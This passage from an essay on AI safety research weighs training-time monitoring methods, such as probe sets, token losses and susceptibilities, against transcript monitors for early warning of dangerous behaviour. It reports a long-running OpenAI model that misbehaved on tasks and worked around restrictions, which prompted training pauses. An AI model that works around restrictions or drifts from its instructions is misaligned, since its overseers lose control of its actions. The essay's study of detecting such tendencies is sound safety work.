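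A probe set designed for reinforcement learning might have done better. A developer could write transcripts in which an agent reaches a restriction, then measure at each checkpoint the probability the model assigns to stopping or working around it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned. So the developer could also place an instruction at the start of a transcript and compare the probability of obeying it after 1,000 tokens and after 100,000. If that probability began to fall several checkpoints before the first real violation, the developer would have had a useful warning.

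But somebody would have had to think of this test beforehand. A signal that nobody had to anticipate, such as a new cluster of susceptibilities, might have been hard to interpret. OpenAI wanted the long-running model to be persistent, so an engineer who saw a mechanism for persistence forming might have taken it for a success.

OpenAI may have the records to investigate this. To test its new safeguards, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had misbehaved. If it kept the training checkpoints, it could run them on the same tasks to find when the tendency to misbehave appeared, then check whether token losses, activations or susceptibilities had changed earlier. It would have to use other runs to set the alarm thresholds.

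The pauses show that a developer may be willing to stop training after a warning. However, OpenAI stopped after incidents or test results, and it is unclear whether any company would stop an expensive run because of an unexplained change in a curve. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining new models doesn't answer that question, because the company said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

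### Facts, timelines and staff

Researchers disagree partly about facts that experiments could establish. They don't know whether dangerous behaviours leave a recognizable trace before they appear in tests, how often they form in distinct steps, or how many false alarms a monitor would give on a large run. Researchers could answer some of these questions within months by planting such behaviours in small models. But they won't know whether the answers apply to frontier models until a developer repeats the work on its own checkpoints.

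Timelines matter because a method that needs five more years of research won't help with a system that arrives in two. In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and expected the theory to inform more robust alignment methods over two years or more. The published repair of a reward model came in 2026, on a 9-billion-parameter model. By then, OpenAI was preparing a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing Astra. Researchers who expect dangerous systems soon will therefore tend to favour probes and transcript monitors, which developers can use now. Those who expect more time, perhaps because pauses become longer or more common, have more reason to study how behaviours form.

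The last disagreement is about where a small number of people should work. Timaeus had eight staff in early 2025, with plans for up to 12 and about $2.5 million for the year. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Moving five people between these fields would change the smaller one much more than the larger one. But five extra people might do more for a method that developers already use than for one whose value for safety is still unproven.

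A developer could start recording token losses on a probe set with a few weeks of engineering, without taking researchers away from other safety work. Measuring susceptibilities requires specialists to improve the samplers, tune them for each model and interpret the results, so the case for it depends much more on what else those specialists could be doing.
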